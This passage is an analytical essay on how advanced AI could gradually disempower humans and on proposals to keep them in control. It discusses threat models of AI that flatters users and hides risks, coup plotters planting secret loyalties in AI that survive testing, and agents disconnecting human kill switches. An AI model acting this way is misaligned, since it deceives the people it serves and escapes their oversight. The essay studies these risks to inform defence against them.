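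The critic also tried to build the best case that everyone would lose. It starts with about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, whose AI systems don't seek power but only partly serve their users. People who delegate more get ahead of their neighbours, so they come to believe that delegating is harmless and that AI may spend some resources on its own ends. Most prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use agents that keep more than 99 percent of the value they produce. Each person gains on other people while humans as a whole fall behind. The critic found this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because radical changes in culture have often happened when an older generation died, and in this future the older generation might not die.

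The critic also thinks people could use AI to help them deal with gradual problems as they appear. A follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment: Shell Games and Flinches*, lists leaving the problem to future AI among the ways people avoid the argument, but that doesn't show that waiting would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that delegation is not a permanent loss as long as people can still replace the systems and revise the arrangement. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the people who notice the problem will still have the votes, money or force to act.

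Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which the loss of influence feeds on itself, but few in which it provokes resistance. He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines a conflict between a resistance movement and "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the technology. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different courses because their institutions differ.

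Jedlička is probably right about the early years, when a strike by nurses or electricians could still stop a country. But the Luddites lost after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state with advanced AI to predict and suppress unrest far more effectively. Resistance would have the best chance while the economy and the army still needed people.

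### What oil states show

Some governments already live largely on income that depends little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that a government becomes less responsive when it doesn't depend on taxpayers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse". According to the summary in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), rulers who can get their wealth from natural resources have less reason to provide education, infrastructure or freedom, and rulers with an automated economy could be in the same position.

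Irwin and colleagues go further and claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. International figures for 2023 contradict this for the two monarchies:

| Country | Political rights and civil liberties (out of 100) | Human development (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 98 | 0.97 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 0.94 |
| Saudi Arabia | 8 | 0.90 |
| Oman | 24 | 0.86 |
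| Venezuela | 15 | 0.71 |

The scores for rights come from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates every country. The other scores come from the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The UN places Norway and all three Gulf monarchies in its top group.

The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela. A survey led by Andrés Bello Catholic University found about three-quarters of households in extreme poverty in 2021 and about half in 2022. But oil money that freed the government from needing its people can't explain this poverty. The economy shrank by roughly three-quarters in the years after 2013, as oil prices fell and then oil production collapsed under bad management and, later, American sanctions. Venezuela had also been an electoral democracy for about forty years from 1958, while it lived on oil.

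Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. It has since saved about $2 trillion in a public fund, or roughly $350,000 for each Norwegian, and its governments aim to spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year. A democracy can evidently receive an enormous income from a resource and still serve its people. However, most Norwegian adults work and pay high taxes, so the state still needs them.

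The Gulf monarchies are a closer match. They give their citizens free health care, cheap energy and many public jobs, and charge them no personal income tax, but allow them little say in government. Fear of revolt seems to explain some of this generosity. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, jobs and pay.

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work but can rarely become citizens. The governments depend on these workers yet give them few rights, while supporting citizens generously even though they could manage without much of the citizens' labour. So being needed for work doesn't guarantee political rights, and a state may support people whose work it doesn't need. Rulers can't replace discontented citizens as easily as an employer can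 send home a migrant who complains and hire another.

Statistical studies disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and did not find that they became more authoritarian as they came to rely on resources. Both results would make sense if oil helps existing autocrats survive but rarely destroys an established democracy. Countries that were democratic when automation arrived would then have a better chance of staying democratic than the phrase "intelligence curse" suggests. But every oil state has needed human police, soldiers and officials, so none of them shows what a state would do if it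 needed nobody.

### Why rich countries support people who do not work

Rich countries already support many people whose labour they don't need. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend about 20 percent of their total income on public social programmes, including about 8 percent on pensions. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, see no law of nature that would stop such support from continuing indefinitely. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay. Each keeps paying because the rest would, in effect, punish anyone who stopped. Owners of robots could keep one another paying in the same way.

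State support for people whose work is no longer needed might not last. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because factories needed literate workers living close together in cities, where they could organise strikes. Without those conditions, support for the poor would depend on a fragile agreement among the wealthy, which a shock or a new round of bargaining could end.

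Whether state support would outlast human labour depends on why countries provide it now. The law alone doesn't guarantee it. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that people who have paid into Social Security, the public pension system, have no property right to the benefits, so Congress can vote to reduce them.

Votes seem to matter a good deal to how well states support people. In the 2020 American election, about three-quarters of people over 65 voted, compared with about half of those under 25. Politicians who want to cut pensions usually meet fierce opposition. Children can't vote, and support for them is less secure. In 2021 a larger tax credit for parents, along with other pandemic aid, helped cut child poverty in the United States to 5.2 percent. Congress let the increase lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent the following year. Most people probably sympathise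 with poor children at least as much as with pensioners, so sympathy can't explain the difference.

Foreign aid gives a rough idea of what sympathy alone achieves, since the recipients neither vote nor pay taxes in the donor countries. In 2023 rich donor countries gave about 0.37 percent of their national income, some of it for strategic reasons. If the world economy doubled thirteen times, which would bring it to about the Earth's energy limit, 0.37 percent of world income would be thirty times everything the world produces today. Owners who gave even that small share could therefore keep everyone comfortable, provided that food and energy had not become too expensive. But the recipients could not insist on these gifts. When the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, the people who lost clinics and food had no vote on the decision.

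Today's pensioners also depend on other people's labour. Workers pay for their pensions, expect to need pensions themselves, and can strike or vote if a government breaks its promises. A fully automated economy would have no such workers. Everyone without capital would be in the pensioners' position, and their main remaining protection would be their votes, which would work only if those who control the police and the army accepted the result.

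### Automated police and armies

A ruler who ignores an election needs other people to cooperate. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces did not shoot. The government fell within weeks. Earlier that year the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and under its new command his army was among the units that killed at least hundreds of people, so a single refusal may not be enough.

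The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will stop it. Suppose a coup needs the help of 1,000 officers, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody stops it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. If machines do most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, the chance is about 90 percent. Real officers watch one another and often all join the side that seems to be winning, so coups succeed far more often than the first figure implies, but plotters with machines would still have many fewer people to persuade.

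In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to take power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that survives testing, and use it after the army has adopted them. Or the leaders of a company or government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan the coup, design weapons and break into computers. Faithful AI agents would make all three easier, because the plotters could rely on them.

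Watching the population would also take fewer people. East Germany's secret police used about 91,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers to watch 16 million people. Drexler expected that a state with replicators could fill people's surroundings with tiny surveillance devices and use AI to listen to everyone, without employing half the population as listeners.

Unlike a coup, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require anyone to break the law or even want more power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which criticizes their account, argues that coups are the greater danger because they would leave power in fewer hands. But the slower process would also make a coup easier. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Civil servants ignored its orders, workers held a general strike that cut off the city's transport,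 water and power, and the coup collapsed within a week. Kapp had soldiers, but he also needed civil servants and workers to govern. If machines had been running the ministries and the waterworks, these people could not have stopped him by refusing to work.

Engineers could design automated forces to refuse unlawful orders, and the machines would not obey such orders out of fear of a commander or hatred of protesters. Such an army might protect an election better than human soldiers do, but much would depend on who could change its instructions. Someone who wants to turn a human army against the public has to win over its officers a few at a time, and any of them may reveal the plan, whereas a single software update could change every machine overnight. Citizens would have the most influence over who controls those updates before the machines replaced the soldiers, while the government still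 needed people to carry out its orders.

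## Proposals for keeping humans in control

While governments and firms still need human workers and soldiers, people could use that leverage to secure protections that would outlast it. They could ask for an income, a share of the machines, new institutions or a tax on the largest fortunes. Each would guard against some of the four losses (dilution, unfaithful agents, expropriation and political exclusion) but do little about the others. Somebody would also have to enforce these protections once human labour had no value.

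### From gifts to capital with an off switch

Trammell and Ho rank plans for sharing the wealth of an automated economy by how much control over capital they would give citizens. Philanthropy ranks lowest because it gives them none. It would last only while robot owners kept pressing one another to give. Trammell and Ho don't know of anyone who proposes relying on it.

With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. If the law set the payments as a fixed share of total income, they would grow with the economy. World income is now about $14,000 a person, so dividing 10 percent of it equally would give each person $1,400 a year. If world income doubled thirteen times and the population stayed the same, the annual payment would rise to about $11 million. A basic income could therefore protect people from dilution better than many private savings would. But citizens could enforce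 the payments only by voting, and their votes would have an effect only if tax collectors, courts and police accepted the result. Free housing, food and other state services would depend on the same officials.

A sovereign wealth fund is capital that the state owns. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps pay for public services. The state can influence firms as a shareholder as well as through laws, and it still receives its dividends if a firm moves abroad. Company law and the courts enforce the fund's claims on firms, but citizens need votes to make the state share the money. A ruler who no longer needed the citizens could keep the dividends, so a large fund might even make it more tempting to exclude them from politics.

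The fund would also have to reinvest nearly all its income to keep its share. Suppose it starts with 20 percent of all capital, and capital doubles every year if its owners reinvest all their income. If the fund pays out 13 percent of its income and other owners pay out nothing, it will have about 9 percent of all capital after thirteen years and about 1.7 percent after forty.

Universal basic capital would give shares directly to citizens. They would receive the dividends and vote at shareholders' meetings, and the law might stop them from selling all their shares. A government could empty a state fund without touching anyone's account, but it would have to take this capital from millions of owners. Those owners would still depend on courts, share registers and managers who carried out shareholders' votes, and they might find it hard to act together. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic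 fund that used its voting power aggressively might give citizens more control over firms than millions of separate holdings.

Trammell and Ho give several reasons why a government might provide people with capital instead of paying them cash and letting them buy shares. People who are used to living on wages may save too little, and small investors may get worse returns than a large fund. In a world of self-copying drones, a few very rich owners might also turn their capital into political power, so anyone who keeps some capital would also help to protect their neighbours.

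The most direct form of control would assign each citizen particular machines and a device that could redirect, disable or destroy them. Trammell and Ho, who call this a kill switch, discuss it mainly as the extreme case of control, and warn that doing it badly would carry immense risks. Citizens could use the switches much as workers use strikes. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. They note that when machines took over heavy work, people who wanted to stay fit had to start going to the gym. Citizens may likewise have to deliberately create the power that their work used to give them.

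The owner of a switch can use it without a court or police force, but it gives them little bargaining power if others can quickly replace the machines. If citizens switch off 10 percent of all machines and the stock doubles every year, the remaining machines can make up the loss in about 55 days. If the stock doubles every month, they need less than five days. The switches would therefore work best on things that are slow to replace, perhaps power stations or chip factories.

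Switches could also deter theft. Suppose humans hold 10 percent of all wealth, and agents who seized it would lose 1 percent of all wealth because they would trust the law less afterwards. Seizure would still pay unless humans could destroy at least nine-tenths of their property first. Humans couldn't be sure of destroying that much, because the agents who build and maintain the machines might disconnect the switches. A criminal who found a flaw common to all the switches could also stop the whole economy.

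### Taxing capital that can move

No matter how a government shares out capital at the start, people who save more will gradually own more of it. Trammell and Patel therefore want a steep global tax on large fortunes. They think automation would make such a tax politically easier in some ways. Governments would no longer have to let people keep most of what they earn to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But the economic cost would be higher than it is today, because growth would come from reinvesting capital, which the tax would discourage.

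Capital can also leave a country that raises taxes on it, because an investor can build the next factory abroad without moving the existing one. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of it as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100 percent, this takes no more than a year.

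A small tax haven could become the world's largest economy in the same way. Suppose a haven has 1 percent of all capital and attracts all new investment. With returns of 5 percent, it will have half the world's capital in about fourteen years. With returns of 100 percent, it will have more than half after one year, if it has enough land and energy.

Factories are harder to move today because they need skilled workers nearby. Without that need, Trammell and Patel suggest, factories might even operate in international waters or in space. Other countries can punish today's havens because the havens' real economies are small. A haven that had outgrown the rest of the world could ignore sanctions, or threaten the countries imposing them. Trammell and Patel have a tenuous hope that AI could detect cheating quickly and commit governments to punishing it. But governments would have to trust the AI's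 reports, so this remedy assumes that the AI is already faithful.

Owners can't move land to escape a tax. But nobody would want to own land if the tax on it were higher than the rent, and natural resources bring in only about 5 percent of world income, so a land tax would raise little at first. It could raise much more once land and sunlight limited growth, though by then the largest owners might be strong enough to refuse to pay.

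Trammell and Patel also suggest taxing large inheritances more heavily and requiring rich people to spend a minimum each year. American foundations already have to spend 5 percent of their assets annually. If capital doubled every year, a foundation that spent 5 percent would still grow by about 90 percent, so the minimum would have to be much higher.

All these taxes could slow dilution, but they would help ordinary people only if the state still served them. Otherwise, it could use the same powers to tax away what they owned.

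If governments capped inequality permanently, Trammell and Patel think the future might belong to whoever had the most children. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann revive a proposal of Drexler's that would avoid this and take nothing from present owners. On "Inheritance Day", everyone alive would receive an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. People born later would have only what others gave or left them. Because few people know how to manage resources such as asteroids, Peterson and colleagues propose holding most of each share in trust and releasing it gradually. They acknowledge that nobody has worked out what an equal share would be.

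The new owners would also have trouble defending places that no human had visited. They could sell their claims early and buy something closer to home, but a trust that protected them from foolish sales would also delay sensible sales like this.

### One authority for the whole world

A singleton could easily collect a global tax, because no haven would be outside its reach. It could also stop AI systems from making deals at people's expense. Yudkowsky warned in *Total Nano Domination* that competition between AI projects might not prevent such deals.

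A few days later, in *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton abhorrent. He argued that many separate powers, each able to attack the others, would put enormous resources into defence and race to seize whatever nobody yet owned. Nobody could stop the owner of a remote star system from torturing captive minds there. He wanted some stable rules for the whole world and suggested, among other things, a constitution built into its computers that people might be able to change only by an 80 percent vote.

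*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) uses the term "singleton" for any arrangement that can solve global coordination problems. It need not be an ordinary world government, and some forms would lack the rigidity of a large bureaucracy. A singleton could limit all four losses by capping fortunes, stopping agents from gaining an advantage by skipping safety checks, protecting property and guaranteeing everyone a vote. But whoever directed it could do the opposite, and nobody outside it would be strong enough to stop them.

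One commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* feared any government with absolute power, even a democratic one, and asked why anyone would trust the people who wrote its constitution. Another replied that power corrupts humans but need not corrupt an AI system. That may be true, but that commenter accepted that it would be hard to build such an AI and to trust the people who set it up. A vote might not protect people either. If copies of an agent counted as voters, an agent could win an election by copying itself. People would also depend on agents to carry out the result.

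Another commenter argued that uncertainty about morality favours a singleton, because it can dissolve itself if people change their minds, whereas nobody can recall replicators already spreading through space. A singleton has this advantage only if the people or machines in charge are willing to give up power.

Hanson's replies were mainly about how anyone would create a singleton. If a project announced that its AI would take over the world, he said, everyone else would take this as a declaration of total war. He thought such a war could begin just because a large enough group believed one was under way. Each side would then stop sharing technology and devote everything to winning. Yudkowsky objected that he had attacked nobody, and that the technology itself might let one AI project take everything, even if the projects shared their discoveries.

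Hanson said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if that were true. He also agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind. He therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky more about the danger of creating a singleton than about whether to have one. Governments could reduce that danger by creating a singleton through a treaty, but they would all have to agree. A project that won a race would need nobody's agreement, so most people would have little say in what it built.

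### Many checks and no central power

Peterson and colleagues want to avoid a singleton. They argue that people who can give the first very powerful AI the right goals should also be able to stop it from taking over the world. They would rather spread such systems among many parties with different aims, so that none could dominate. This plan would protect people only if it constrained every developer, including any who wanted their own AI to take over.

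Peterson and colleagues take the United States Constitution as their main model. The framers concentrated on preventing tyranny, and they set parts of the government against each other even though this slowed decisions. Peterson and colleagues think the system kept most of its integrity for 150 years, but for about half of that time it also protected slavery. Checks between powerful groups may do little for people whom all of those groups exclude, and humans could be in that position among superintelligent agents.

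The checks would also need computers that no agent could break into. Peterson and colleagues point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a mathematical proof of its security and has withstood a large test attack. If the proof's assumptions hold, even a superintelligence can't break the software. But the proof assumes the chip works as described, and a manufacturer could hide a back door in the chip. Companies also rarely adopt security measures that cost even 3 percent more.

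For nanotechnology weapons, Peterson and colleagues suggest a network of automatic monitors that watch for attacks and for faults in each other. The monitors would keep what they saw secret unless it met conditions everyone had agreed on beforehand. All countries would switch on the network at the same time. But a country that was ready first might attack before the others could switch on their part. Even a country that wanted peace might strike for fear that another would. Peterson and colleagues admit they have no simple answer. Fast self-replication would make the problem worse because a country would gain more by moving first.

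### A loyal representative for each person

Another proposal is to give everyone an AI representative with a legal duty of loyalty to that person alone, much like the duty a lawyer owes a client. The representative could read every contract, vote its client's shares, warn of a new tax and stop the client from signing away property.

In an online debate, a sceptic argued that a much cleverer species ignores the institutions of the species it overtakes, as humans ignored the elaborate social rules of chimpanzees. A supporter of AI representatives replied that apes had no way to hire humans as trustees. Even if they had, though, they couldn't have read the accounts to check what the trustees were doing.

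Courts and professional bodies help keep human trustees honest, but they might rely on agents with the same faults as the representative. A law could specify for developers what a loyal representative should do, but it couldn't ensure that a representative was loyal.

Some supporters hope to solve this with a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter. Software on a blockchain could stop a representative from spending money without its client's consent, but it couldn't check whether the client had received honest advice. It might also fail to protect the money. Peterson and colleagues describe the DAO, a program that held investors' money on the Ethereum blockchain. Attackers used a flaw in its code to take about $60 million. Because the code had permitted the withdrawal, people had to decide that it was theft, and Ethereum's users reversed it by moving to a new version of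 the system.

Loyal representatives would still be very valuable if people could build them. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, representatives as capable as their rivals could help people keep roughly the influence they started with. Someone who started with nothing would have little to bargain with, even with an excellent representative.

### Saving and building early

People could also act without waiting for a new law. Hanson compares influencing the distant future to splashing in a river to affect someone at its mouth. Most splashes disappear almost at once, so he looks for things that last or accumulate.

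Through most of history, for example, investments have grown faster than the economy, so a patient investor could have more influence on the future than on the present. Hanson expects assets in a robot economy to grow only about as fast as everything else, so saving would preserve an owner's share but not increase it.

Hanson also suggests founding a long-lived organisation with a fixed purpose, or taking control of an existing one such as a church or a government. Such organisations often drift from their founders' aims. For example, Henry Ford II left the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that it had lost touch with the capitalism that paid for it. AI managers might keep to a founder's plan much more reliably, but only if they were faithful to it from the start.

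Laws, languages and cities last partly because many people would have to change them together. That also makes them hard to influence, so Hanson advises acting on the parts of today's economy that most resemble a future robot society. For example, someone who wants that society to have many competing firms and decentralised security could promote both in the computer industry now. When he wrote this in 2016, he thought ordinary AI might take two to four centuries to match people. AI agents now write much of the software at some companies, so there may be far less time to shape these institutions than he assumed.

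If emulations came first, people could also have their brains copied, which would fill part of the future with minds like theirs. Hanson expects old emulations to retire and run more slowly. Retired emulations would fear wars and revolutions among the faster ones as much as humans would, so they and humans would have reason to work together for stability.

### How the proposals compare

Loyal representatives, trusts with AI managers, a singleton run by AI systems and a tax treaty policed by AI all assume that people can already make faithful agents, so none of them can solve the problem of how to make such agents. Decentralised checks and off switches assume less, because they could still work if some agents misbehaved, though not if all the agents had the same fault. Property rights for AIs would mainly address expropriation.

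| Proposal | Dilution | Unfaithful agents | Expropriation | Political exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Helps while owners keep giving | No help | No help | No help |
| Basic income | Helps if payments are a fixed share of total income | No help | No help | No help, and depends on people's votes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Helps if it reinvests enough | No help | Little help | Could make it worse |
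| Universal basic capital | Helps people who don't sell or overspend | No help | Some help, because there are many owners to rob | Some help |
| Capital with an off switch | Helps in the same way as basic capital | Helps if agents can't disconnect the switch | Helps if owners can destroy most of what a thief wants | Some help, as a substitute for strikes |
| Global capital tax | Helps if capital can't escape | No help | Could become a means of it | No help, and needs a state that serves people |
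| Inheritance Day | Helps if others respect the claims | No help | No help, because the claims are hard to defend | Little help |
| Singleton | Could stop it | Could stop competition from favouring them, but may itself depend on them | Could prevent it or carry it out | Could prevent it or make it permanent |
| Decentralised checks | No help | Some help if agents have different flaws | Some help, unless the powerful groups all exclude humans | Some help, with the same exception |
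| Loyal AI representatives | Helps people who already own something | No help, because it assumes faithful agents | Helps against deceptive contracts | Little help |
| Saving and lasting organisations | Helps people who have money to save | No help, because managers must be faithful | No help | No help |
| Shaping institutions early | Depends on the institution | Some help, through more secure computers | Some help if the laws last | Some help if people act while the state needs them |
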